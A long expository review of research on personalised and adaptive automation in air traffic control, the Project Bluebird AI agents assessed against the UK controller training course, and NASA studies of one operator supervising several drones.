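Maria, an invented controller, likes to resolve conflicts early. When the aircraft are 60 miles apart, a little over five minutes from the crossing, she turns A 15 degrees to the right. A passes 60 × sin 7.5°, or 7.8 miles, behind B. She has given one instruction and can attend to other traffic. Her colleague Tom waits until the aircraft are 40 miles apart, in case a change of wind or speed removes the problem. Then he turns both of them 8 degrees to the right, and they pass with a gap of 40 × sin 8°, or 5.6 miles. Each aircraft makes a smaller turn, but Tom has to give two instructions and monitor a smaller gap.

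Neither controller has made a mistake. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes four ways to solve a right-angle conflict by turning alone, and controllers can also change an aircraft's speed or height. If software advised Tom to turn A early, the advice would be sound, but he would have to work out why it differed from his own plan. Controllers resisted several earlier advisory tools, and Westin attributes this partly to such mismatches.

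### MUFASA's disguised replays

Nobody could yet build software that imitated a particular controller, so Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst used recorded human solutions instead. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees, solved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulated scenarios. The researchers repeated the scenarios but rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points so that the controllers would not recognise them. About two weeks later, the controllers faced the same conflicts again, with advice they believed was automated. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict safely in a different way.

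Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds against 5.9. The amount of traffic had almost as large an effect on acceptance. Controllers accepted 74.6% of all advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate the advice when they were short of time. If so, a high acceptance rate can result from time pressure as well as from good advice.

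The controllers rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions. (TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61.) To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran a second set of simulations with 14 Swedish controllers, reported in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20, whatever the style and whether the researchers attributed the advice to a person or to a machine. Some participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. The follow-up therefore gives little support to MUFASA's main result, but was too small to overturn it.

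The study did show that a controller's style is hard to define. Seven of the 14 consistently solved the test conflict so that aircraft A passed behind B. When the researchers asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve it, nobody chose that arrangement, and four chose the reverse. Whether a controller counted as consistent also depended on whether the researchers compared which aircraft the controller turned, the direction of the turn, or which aircraft ended up in front. A "replay" could therefore match the controller's habit in one respect but not in another.

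MUFASA also did not let controllers change an aircraft's altitude. Some of the research reviewed in *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) found that controllers prefer altitude changes to turns, so some of the replayed solutions may have been the controllers' second choices.

### How MAHALO built its advice

MAHALO aimed to replace the replays with machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes how controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six versions of each of six scenarios. For each conflict, the software received a small image of a "solution space diagram", which marks the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft too close to another. It also received the controller's answer, sorted into one of 16 ranges of heading change, such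 as 11 to 15 degrees to the right. A neural network then learned to predict the range from the image.

This worked for the controllers as a group but not for individuals, because 36 conflicts per person were too few. The researchers instead built each personal model by hand from patterns in the controller's six solutions to the same conflict. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart they kept the pair. MAHALO therefore tested rough, hand-built models of each controller's style, and its results provide little evidence of how well a fully learned profile would work. In an earlier experiment, van Rooijen and colleagues had trained personal models successfully, but their twelve participants were novices, and the models predicted best for the most consistent participants.

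Each controller later received three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own sketch, and group advice came from the network trained on everyone's solutions. Optimised advice came from a reinforcement-learning program that adjusted a standard conflict-solving algorithm to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of the controllers' habits.

The advice also came with three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only a line for the proposed heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, so the controller could see which other headings were safe. The highest added a sentence giving the reason for the solution, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

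### Mixed results in Italy and Sweden

Four to six weeks after the manual session, the controllers returned to supervise an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a solution to each conflict. They could accept the proposal, adjust it or change it to a climb or descent, and the Swedish group could also reject it outright. Each controller saw the same two conflicts nine times, once for every combination of advice and explanation. The analysis covered 18 controllers in Italy, who averaged 21 years of experience, and 14 in Sweden, who averaged 16.5.

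| Measure | Italy, 68° crossing | Italy, 134° crossing | Sweden, 68° crossing | Sweden, 134° crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | Mostly optimised advice | No significant difference | Mostly personal advice | Mostly personal and group advice |
| Agreement | Optimised above personal and group | Depended on the explanation | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and group above optimised |
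| Response time | No significant difference | No significant difference | Personal faster than group | No significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference | Weak overall effect; no two kinds of advice differed significantly | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Controllers' changes followed the same split. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they altered the passing distance by an average of 0.5 miles for optimised advice, 1.5 for advice from the group model and 1.6 for personal advice. The order was reversed in the Swedish version, with 2.0 miles for optimised advice, 1.5 for group and 0.7 for personal, but no two of the Swedish averages differed significantly.

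The project had also meant to study trust, but none of the seven measures that Westin and colleagues report is a trust rating. They ranked acceptance, from accepting the advice to changing or rejecting it, so there is no percentage to compare with MUFASA's 75%.

One reason for the split is that the optimised advice differed between the two countries. In Italy the program acted early and aimed for a gap of about 7 miles. In Sweden, where the researchers had given it different options, it acted late and aimed for about 10.5 miles. Another reason is that the personal profiles were sometimes inaccurate. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice built from their own records.

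Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The Swedish results partly support this, but the Italian ones don't. A pattern involving preferred passing distance does recur. The researchers split the controllers at each site into those whose usual passing distance was close to the optimised advice and those whose distance was further from it. With seven measures, three levels of explanation, two conflicts and two countries, this allowed 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and in ten of them the controllers whose preference was closer to the advice responded better. The researchers made the split after the fact and the measures overlap, so this is only suggestive. Still, it points to a setting for how much room the controller likes to leave, which is much simpler than a model of a person's whole style.

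More explanation brought no general benefit, and results tended to be slightly worse with it. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with group advice rose as the explanation became more detailed, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. Westin and colleagues think the extra detail let controllers see how the planned distance differed from their own preference. An explanation should help people reject advice that does not suit the situation, so this outcome is acceptable, and acceptance is a poor measure of how good an explanation is.

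### Does familiar advice help or lower the guard?

MUFASA's one-second saving could mean that controllers can check matched advice faster, or that they check it less because it looks familiar. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need to give controllers wrong advice. The experimenter could propose a solution in the controller's own style that leaves the aircraft an unsafe 4 miles apart, then an equally unsafe one in a colleague's style, and count how often controllers accept each. Neither project did this, and MUFASA's researchers told participants that every proposal would solve the conflict.

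A machine that imitates controllers will also make their mistakes, as Barry Kirwan and Mary Flynn noted when they worked on an earlier European advisory tool. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), MAHALO's design guidelines, recommends that software look for the best solution rather than merely mimic people, adapt that solution to the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explain itself when it goes against them. It also recommends that designers check personalised advice against performance targets. This would expose an adviser that uses too much fuel or time overall, but the average could easily hide a controller's weakness in one rare type of conflict.

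Even safe advice can also keep a controller from seeing better solutions. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, warns that personalised tools may push operators towards one way of solving a problem. MAHALO's proposals always gave one instruction to one aircraft, so Tom, who turns both aircraft, could never have received advice in his own style. CORDIS also notes that a controller with an adviser may have to devise a solution and then compare it with the machine's. The guidelines recommend saving this effort by giving the advice before the controller has decided, but the controller then has no independent plan to check it against.

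A profile also goes out of date as the controller learns. If the software updates the profile from the solutions a controller accepts, it will partly be learning from its own suggestions, and a habit it has encouraged will look like the controller's preference. Designers could avoid this by updating the profile only from conflicts that the controller solves without advice. Solving these conflicts would also give the controller the regular manual practice that Bainbridge recommended.

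In their follow-up to MUFASA, Westin and colleagues proposed turning the problem into a training method. The software would start by matching the controller closely, then gradually move towards better solutions as trust grew. Nobody has tested this on controllers. Controllers would come to trust the software because its advice was familiar, before it had shown that the advice was good. Westin warns that matching can raise trust and acceptance regardless of how well a system performs. Openly showing controllers their habits, as in the "mirroring" proposed for grid operators, would pursue the same aim without covertly steering them.

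Software that reinforced individual styles would also work against controllers' training, which deliberately makes their methods alike. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, so a colleague needs to be able to see at once what is going on. For now, the evidence best supports a modest form of personalisation, in which controllers set their preferred passing distance, within limits, and the software optimises the rest.

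### Shifting work when the operator is overloaded

Profiles of an operator's current state are meant to let the machine take over some tasks before the operator falls behind. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, describe STARSKY, a flight-simulator testbed for this idea. Participants fly a simulated Rafale fighter, strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. Their pilot study compared three arrangements:

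| Arrangement | Mission performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64.4% | 33.3% | 14.4 |
| Pilot can switch on a simple autopilot | 81.3% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI recommends taking over; pilot accepts or refuses | 88.8% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

The study's design provides little support for its impressive figures. Everyone flew without assistance first, then with the autopilot, then with the AI, and repeated the same sequence. The mission stayed largely the same throughout, so practice alone could have produced some of the improvement. Paul and colleagues report neither significance tests nor the number of participants. Their averages are all consistent with eight flights per arrangement, perhaps four people flying each one twice. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen in the front of the brain, but the results do not show that these signals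 triggered the AI's recommendations. The study demonstrates a testbed but does not establish whether adapting to the pilot's state helps.

A 2016 experiment by Aricò and colleagues is better evidence because the operator's state did control the support. Twelve student air traffic controllers in Toulouse worked through simulated traffic with and without extra automation, which came on when an index computed from their brain signals indicated overload. It came on mostly in the demanding periods and reduced the students' mental workload. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of having help at all, because that would take a third condition with the same amount of help at moments unrelated to the student's state. Lower workload also does not show that the students could have taken the tasks back if the automation had failed.

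Software could also respond to controllers' decisions instead of their bodily reactions. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) examines this approach for air traffic control. A poor or late decision is a more direct sign of trouble than a fast heartbeat, which may only be the result of climbing stairs. However, help triggered by a decision may arrive after the trouble has begun.

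The European project CODA, which ran until February 2026, aimed to act earlier by predicting problems such as a peak in workload and switching on AI tools in advance (Bonelli, 2026, *Human Machine Performance Envelope. Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant evaluation*). CODA's summary of its final tests reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue but gives no figures. The technology is at an early stage, and in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) plan to delegate only non-critical support tasks. This limit is sensible because, if the software misjudges a controller's state, the controller loses a minor task but keeps control of the traffic.

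### Consent and the employer's use of profiles

A system can match its advice to a controller by recording how much room they leave between aircraft, but a manager could also use that record to decide who is too cautious or too bold. Readings of heart and brain activity are more intimate, and they may reveal an illness that would make a controller lose their medical certificate. In STARSKY, the sensor readings appeared live on the mission commander's dashboard. That may be acceptable in an experiment with volunteers, but in a workplace it would let a supervisor watch an employee's stress from minute to minute.

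An employer that keeps such profiles of controllers needs a legal basis other than consent, because EU data protection law requires consent to be freely given and regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse their employer freely. Keeping health data requires a stronger justification. The EU AI Act bans software that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Detecting a pilot's fatigue to prevent accidents falls outside the ban, while a tool marketed as detecting stress or frustration comes closer to what the ban covers. The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. Employers will have to tell workers before using such a system.

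MUFASA's controllers did not know that the advice was their own, and the experiment would have failed if they had. An employer has no such reason to hide how a working tool adapts, especially if the tool gradually moves people away from their habits. Controllers should be able to see their profile, correct it and work without it.

There is also a practical reason to keep profiles out of performance reviews. Controllers who expect a manager to read their profile may handle traffic the way they think the manager would like, and the software would then learn a style they don't use on an ordinary shift. European airlines face the same problem with pilots' flight data, and EU rules require their monitoring programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. A similar arrangement for controllers would need an agreed exception for dangerous habits that settles in advance who may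 identify the controller and whether the first response is retraining.

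## Project Bluebird: AI agents sit the air traffic controllers' simulator course

In Project Bluebird, AI agents direct simulated aircraft themselves, and instructors from a British training college mark them much as they would human trainees. Bluebird's researchers rely on the standards all controllers share, whereas MAHALO fitted its advice to individual controllers. The researchers hope controllers will find it easier to work with software, and eventually supervise it, if it handles traffic in ways they were taught to recognise.

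Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main provider of air traffic control), the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the University of Exeter. More than 40 experts take part, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, and NATS shares the cost with UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body. Controllers already have software that predicts flight paths and flags conflicts, but they still have to work out what to do. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* attributes the slow progress towards automated decisions partly to academic research that simplifies the job to suit the technology.

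### A digital twin of London's upper airspace

The agents work in a digital twin of the 32 sectors that NATS runs from its London Area Control Centre. Pepper, Keane and colleagues built the twin from records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, as described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). A researcher chooses a sector for an agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths, but when one enters the agent's sector, the twin calculates its movement from the agent's instructions. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, which helps agents that learn by trial and error.

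A controller doesn't know an aircraft's exact weight, the precise wind or how quickly the pilot will respond. The twin therefore draws each climb and descent from a range fitted to past flights, and agents see only a forecast of the wind that moves the aircraft. Pepper and colleagues also tested the twin's best single predictions on a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, these predictions were off by an average of 566 feet per minute, against 1,009 for the industry's standard model. Even an error of 566 feet per minute, if it lasts two minutes, puts an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted altitude, which exceeds the vertical separation minimum.

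### The course and its machine version

New NATS trainees take a five-month course called Area Basic. Besides classroom lessons, they complete about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, using a radar display and paper strips for recording their instructions. A member of staff plays the pilots over a simulated radio. Instructors grade each exercise on six competencies. Trainees do not see the final exercises until the examination.

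To make a version for machines, which they call Machine Basic Training, the researchers started with the 39 course objectives that the college assesses through practical work. They dropped objectives such as aviation law, which the college tests in written or oral exams. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped them turn the 39 practical objectives into 64 more specific criteria. They kept 39 of the criteria in full (a different list from the 39 objectives) and 3 in part, and left out 22.

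| Competency | What a human trainee must show | Machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeps aircraft apart by methods that stay safe without further instructions | Nearly all kept |
| Controlling | Gives effective headings, climbs and descents that suit each aircraft | Mostly kept; researchers can switch the wind off |
| Planning | Foresees conflicts and prepares for them | Mostly kept; software fills in the flight strips |
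| Coordination | Agrees with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will cross the boundary, and keeps to it | Agreements fixed in advance; the agent has to meet them |
| Communication | Uses correct radio phrases and manages the frequency | Left out, except for handing aircraft over on time |
| Human factors | Has a good attitude to training and recovers from mistakes | Left out |

The researchers left out communication because agents send their instructions as text in a fixed format. Teaching them to speak would have added engineering work without showing whether they could separate aircraft. But the twin lets an agent instruct several aircraft at once, while a human has to speak to them in turn and check that each pilot repeats the instruction correctly. If each exchange takes ten seconds, instructing six aircraft takes a human controller a minute. The agents therefore do not face one of the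 main limits on how much traffic a person can handle. Human factors had no obvious equivalent in software, and the researchers postponed adapting it for agents.

In the examination, an agent controls traffic in three hidden 30-minute exercises while an instructor watches. For each exercise, the instructor grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then reads all three reports and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The assessor may excuse an isolated slip but not a repeated flaw in technique. There is no numerical pass mark like the one for reactor operators, and a candidate must be rated satisfactory in every competency to pass.

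### Hawk and Falcon

Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the examination in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers took from training materials, instructors' comments and interviews with experts. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising levels sooner. Hawk chooses only the next instruction and doesn't plan a complete flight. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and heights. It adjusts the paths repeatedly, keeping changes that help satisfy its safety rules, get aircraft to their agreed exits and shorten routes.

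| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a fixed requirement of its calculations. Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling in individual exercises because its rules came from controllers, whereas Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that the college teaches.

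In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit levels, one of them badly enough to involve two other sectors. In response to the assessor's comments, the developers made Hawk give more priority to exit levels, detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level, but some of this improvement may not carry over to new traffic. The paper describes only three examination exercises, so Hawk was probably retested on the same ones after its developers had read detailed reports on its first attempt. The college has 12 versions of the assessment for human trainees, and using different ones for a retest would remove this doubt.

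At least one agent failed because of limited processing power, a cause that would not apply to a human trainee. In CANSO's interview *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS explained that the team had limited how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up in real time, and that it then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon attributed the problem to processing power and thought the design itself was sound.

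### Safety without further instructions

Both agents failed on safety, although neither let two aircraft come too close during the examinations that the safety comments describe. The assessor recorded that Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and gave one unsafe instruction, and that Falcon failed to ensure separation several times. A controller ensures separation if the aircraft will stay apart without further instructions, regardless of the wind or how slowly a pilot responds.

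In an invented example, aircraft A is at 30,000 feet and needs to climb to 36,000. Aircraft B is flying level at 33,000, and in three minutes the two will be within 5 miles of each other. If A climbs at *r* feet per minute, its height above B at that moment will be

gap = 30,000 + 3*r* − 33,000 = 3*r* − 3,000

The gap has to be at least 1,000 feet, so A must climb at 1,333 feet per minute or faster. An agent that predicts 2,000 may clear A straight to 36,000 feet, and usually nothing will go wrong. But if A is heavy and climbs at only 1,200, the gap will be 600 feet. A trained controller would clear A to 32,000 feet first and continue the climb after the two aircraft have passed each other. If the radio fails in the meantime, A levels off safely below B.

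It makes sense to mark the method as well as the result, because an examination is too short to reveal rare accidents. If losses of separation happened at random at a steady rate, a clean record would give a 95% upper limit of about

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ hours observed

Three half-hour exercises without a loss of separation rule out only rates above two an hour, and a rate of two an hour would be catastrophic in real airspace. An instructor who sees the agent take six gambles that happen to succeed learns much more about it than from the clean record.

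### Checking the examiners and the simulator

These grades depend on judgement, so the researchers tested whether instructors agreed with each other. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. One measure of their agreement was Kendall's W, which in its basic form is

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *m* instructors each rank *n* runs. The researchers add up each run's ranks, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. *W* is 1 if all the instructors give the same order and 0 if the totals are all equal. Suppose two of three instructors rank three runs 1, 2, 3 and the third ranks them 1, 3, 2. The totals are 3, 7 and 8, *S* is 14, and *W* is about 0.78.

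Agreement between instructors was 0.64, far higher than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees, so the grading scheme remains usable when the candidate is software. At 0.64, two instructors can still easily disagree about a run, which is a good reason for an assessor to read several reports before deciding. Agreement also doesn't rule out a weakness that all the instructors overlook.

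The exercises must also pose the same problems in the twin as at the college. To check this, the researchers fed the twin the instructions that trainees had given on the college simulator and compared the aircraft's positions in the two systems. Instructors suggested that the positions should differ by no more than 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the separation minimum in each direction.

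| Examination exercise | Trainee runs | Average horizontal error (nautical miles) | Average vertical error (feet) | Aircraft within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 | 32 | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 | 37 | 92.1% |

The limits are generous, since two aircraft each misplaced by 2.5 miles in opposite directions would be 5 miles wrong relative to each other. The average errors are about a tenth of that limit or less. Exercise 3 has the smallest average horizontal error but the most aircraft outside the limits, so a few large errors don't show up in the averages. Staff examined those aircraft by hand to make sure that the errors had not created or removed a conflict. These results are good evidence that the twin reproduces the college's simulator, whose aircraft are more predictable than real ones.

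The twin's accuracy in real airspace is a separate question. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence that would be needed to assure the twin for its intended use, and say they do not yet claim to have done so.

### Shadow trials and a newer agent

The partners' next big aim was a trial on live traffic. Under the plan for 2026 that Karp and Iannotta described in *Aerospace America*, flight data would leave NATS's operations centre at Swanwick through a one-way link, an agent would instruct digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its work with that of the controllers on duty. In an earlier trial on recorded traffic, an agent had controlled the London Middle sector while people controlled the sector above it. The Turing Institute called the results of that earlier trial promising.

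Keane and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the project had recently gained access to live data and was still developing the ability to use it. The partners do not appear to have published results from a live trial since then.

Such a trial would avoid one weakness of ordinary shadow mode, because the digital aircraft obey the agent and it has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier decisions. But controllers in neighbouring sectors would be responding to the real aircraft. If the agent sent a digital aircraft across the boundary too low, nobody on the other side would phone to object or move other traffic out of the way. The comparison would therefore be less reliable at the edges of the agent's sector, where coordination matters, than inside it.

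Researchers have built five mature agents with the twin, including one that uses reinforcement learning. A newer design, Mallard, addresses the failing that kept Hawk from passing. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, which is designed for future airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided lanes. Parallel lanes are 7 nautical miles apart, 2 more than the minimum separation between aircraft.

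Before Mallard commits to a plan, it simulates the next hour in the twin with different winds and slow pilots. It also simulates 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives another instruction. If it finds a conflict, it tries standard solutions in order, such as moving both aircraft to side lanes or sending one lower, and simulates the whole sector again after each. If no combination works within three layers of changes, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a person. That person would take over a sector in which every standard solution had just failed, and might not have helped control it recently. Kent and colleagues have tried Mallard on only a few of the course's exercises, and it has not yet taken the examination. Controllers who reviewed its logic found it broadly familiar.

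### Selecting human trainees

NATS also uses the twin to assess people applying for controller training. NATS (2026) reports that applicants took tests in autumn 2025 on BLADE, a platform built from the twin. BLADE scored them on safety, efficiency and task completion, and recruiters could also judge their communication, problem solving and situation awareness.

Nobody knows yet whether these scores predict who will become a good controller. NATS expects to learn more once the first group has gone through the college and started work. Even then, it will have results only for the applicants it accepted, so it won't know whether BLADE rejected people who would have done well. It could test for this by admitting some applicants near the cut-off regardless of their BLADE score and comparing their progress.

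NATS wants to add AI-assisted predictions and use the results in career-long development, which would turn a selection test into a lasting user profile. A score from before training should quickly lose influence once instructors have watched the person control traffic.

### An examination designed for people

For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed and interviewed controllers in two UK operations rooms. Controllers initially trusted an unfamiliar colleague because they trusted the training and approval process that colleague had been through. They then adjusted to what they saw, using more shortcuts with colleagues they knew well and working more cautiously and explicitly with newcomers. An AI agent that had passed a recognised course could start with a similar level of trust.

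Controllers also apply these standards to software. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which controllers watched Hawk and Falcon on displays that marked the aircraft relevant to each decision. They noticed that Hawk treated it as a problem when one aircraft was catching another at 12 knots, a gain of a mile every five minutes. They could not understand why it kept a different aircraft on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let it resume its own route. Falcon displayed complete plans, which one comment described as "a lot to interpret". The controllers often thought the agents fell short of good controlling, and they trusted them less when a mistake recurred. These preliminary findings suggest that a supervisor can spot odd behaviour more easily in software that normally works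 in a familiar way.

The objection to testing AI agents this way is that an examination for people can be short because examiners can assume a lot about human abilities. A trainee who handles three exercises well will probably also cope with similar callsigns or a frozen radar picture, but software that does equally well in the exercises might fail at either. A person's skill also doesn't change overnight, whereas a small revision to an agent's code can alter its behaviour everywhere. NATS typically has 5 to 15 groups of sectors open at once, and if the same agent ran them all, its faults would be present in every group.

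A further problem is that Mallard plans with the same twin in which examiners would test it. If the twin makes aircraft climb too fast, a plan that relies on that climb rate will appear safe both during planning and in the examination. Keane and colleagues raise the related question of whether anyone can assure a twin and an agent separately when the two together may behave in ways that neither does alone. They add that operational use would require a deliberate search for ways the system can fail.

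To work with a person, an agent has to explain itself briefly, negotiate with the next sector, and recognise when it has made a mistake or needs help. The machine version of the course leaves out most of this, so passing it should be a minimum requirement, alongside other tests designed for software. At 50 times real speed, one computer could run 1,000 hours of traffic in 20 hours. If there were no losses of separation in that time, the highest plausible rate would fall from two an hour to about one every 333 hours. Testers could also freeze the radar data, duplicate a callsign or delay an instruction, and repeat everything after each revision. The aircraft in these tests should follow a different model from the one the agent uses to plan.

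Bluebird has not yet tested whether shared standards make people better supervisors. Researchers could ask controllers to supervise Hawk and an equally safe agent with less familiar methods, insert the same dangerous instructions into both agents' output, and count how many the controllers stop. Familiar methods might make errors easier to notice, or might lead people to check less, as with advice in a controller's own style. The experiment should also require controllers to take over suddenly after a long quiet period. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their approval for a sector. If agents take over the routine work, regulators will have to decide whether hours spent watching them count. Those hours should count only if the takeover tests show that supervisors keep their skill.

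## NASA's drone ground station: training one person to supervise several aircraft

The operator of a modern drone uploads a route, goes through the checks and orders the take-off, and the autopilot can then fly the whole route. Other onboard software avoids traffic and can pick a place to land in an emergency. The operator watches the map, the battery and the radio links, and steps in when something goes wrong. Because most flights need little help, companies and public agencies would like one person to watch several drones at once. NASA's Langley centre in Virginia has trained operators to take responsibility for a drone that nobody on the ground can see. Its Ames centre in California has tested a software assistant for people supervising four drones over a wildfire.

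### How many drones one person can supervise

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, mention a common estimate called fan-out:

fan-out = time from one intervention to the next ÷ length of an intervention

If each drone needs one minute of attention every ten minutes, the fan-out is 10. But this assumes that the drones take turns. Real problems arrive irregularly, so some have to wait while the operator deals with others. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* models this for remote pilots of air taxis, who have to answer calls from air traffic control. In the standard model of a queue with one server, *N* drones each need attention *a* times a minute, for *s* minutes on average:

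busy share = *N* × *a* × *s*

average wait = *s* × busy share / (1 − busy share)

The table applies this to the same invented drones, first with their original intervention times and then with 15 seconds added to each intervention because the operator has to wait for a reply over a slow link.

| Drones | Average wait | Average wait with the slow link |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 seconds | 1 minute 15 seconds |
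| 6 | 1 minute 30 seconds | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
| 8 | 4 minutes | Keeps growing |

Increasing the fleet from four drones to eight makes the wait six times as long. With the slow link, an operator with eight drones never catches up.

Even two alerts can be too many for an operator to handle on time if they overlap. Suppose drone A's battery starts to fail, and ten seconds later drone B loses its main radio link. In the Ames wildfire simulation, operators with the assistant took about 43 seconds to send a drone with a failing battery home, and 67 seconds to both send it home and reassign its route. Langley's rule is to order a drone home 15 seconds after it loses its link, which here is 25 seconds after the first alert. An operator who completes both tasks for A first would order B home 42 seconds late, and at 30 knots B would fly about 650 metres in that time. Dealing with B first avoids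 this delay, but A's battery keeps draining and the operator has to remember to come back to it.

In the queue model, a drone that needs twice as many interventions adds as much work as two drones. This fits a finding from NASA's working group on multi-aircraft operations. In one set of operations, communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did, according to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*. NASA reports that the group also considers routine voice contact with air traffic control a possible barrier to large fleets. An operator can talk to only one controller at a time, even when a single map shows ten drones.

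Langley researchers showed operators still pictures of a ground station with ten vehicles, and the operators expected their attention to suffer badly. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would change the task fundamentally and probably require a new interface. The study recorded only opinions about pictures, but one consultant took it as a sign that more than four aircraft would be problematic. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told *Aerospace America* that the number of aircraft one person can supervise depends on what the operator has to do. In a field study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, although Grosvenor and colleagues note that measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

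Xu and colleagues had six professional drone pilots supervise simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the site. The researchers paused the simulation to ask questions that tested the pilots' situation awareness. The pilots coped with 5 to 10 drones, but with more they mostly waited for alerts and reacted. A pilot could take manual control of only one drone at a time, while the others carried on, returned home or held their position. In an early version, the model automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots said this made them lose track of the rest of the mission, so the designers made the zoom gentler. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit on fleet size, but the study suggests that a display designed for quick takeover of one drone can weaken supervision of the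 others.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which people watch a seven-second clip of a swarm and report the colour of a drone that vanishes. The test measures how many moving objects a person can track, not how well they take control of a drone. To set a limit for a working control room, researchers would need to give many more operators the same failure in fleets of different sizes and time how long each takes to make the drone safe.

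### Langley's course

Before 2023, Langley's remote operators worked under a safety pilot in the field, who could take over at any moment. *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*, by Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, describes the course that allowed operators to fly without a safety pilot. The course trained each person to run only one drone.

Applicants for the course already needed two NASA qualifications, one for running a ground station on site and one for running it remotely. Together, these required field experience and an hour in a simulator. They also needed a medical examination and training in teamwork, airspace limits and battery handling. Only five people qualified.

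The simulator connected a real autopilot and onboard computer to a model of the drone, an eight-rotor Alta 8 Pro. Engineers built the model from wind-tunnel data on a similar aircraft. Trainees used the same ground station software as in live flights, so the controls and automation closely matched the real ones.

The first part of the course covered the software, flight planning and crew communication, and ended with a 40-minute check in the simulator. Anyone who fell short repeated the material. Next came two and a half hours on normal flights, including obstacles, radio coverage and emergency landing sites. Trainees then faced nine emergencies in random order, two of them versions of the same encounter with a light aircraft:

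| Emergency | What the trainee had to do |
|---|---|
| GPS failure | Track the drone by other means; let it land itself, or cut its motors before it drifts out of its permitted area |
| Main radio link lost | Switch to the backup ground station and order the drone home |
| Light aircraft not broadcasting its position (two versions) | Spot it on a separate airspace display, then descend to 200 feet or land at the nearest emergency site |
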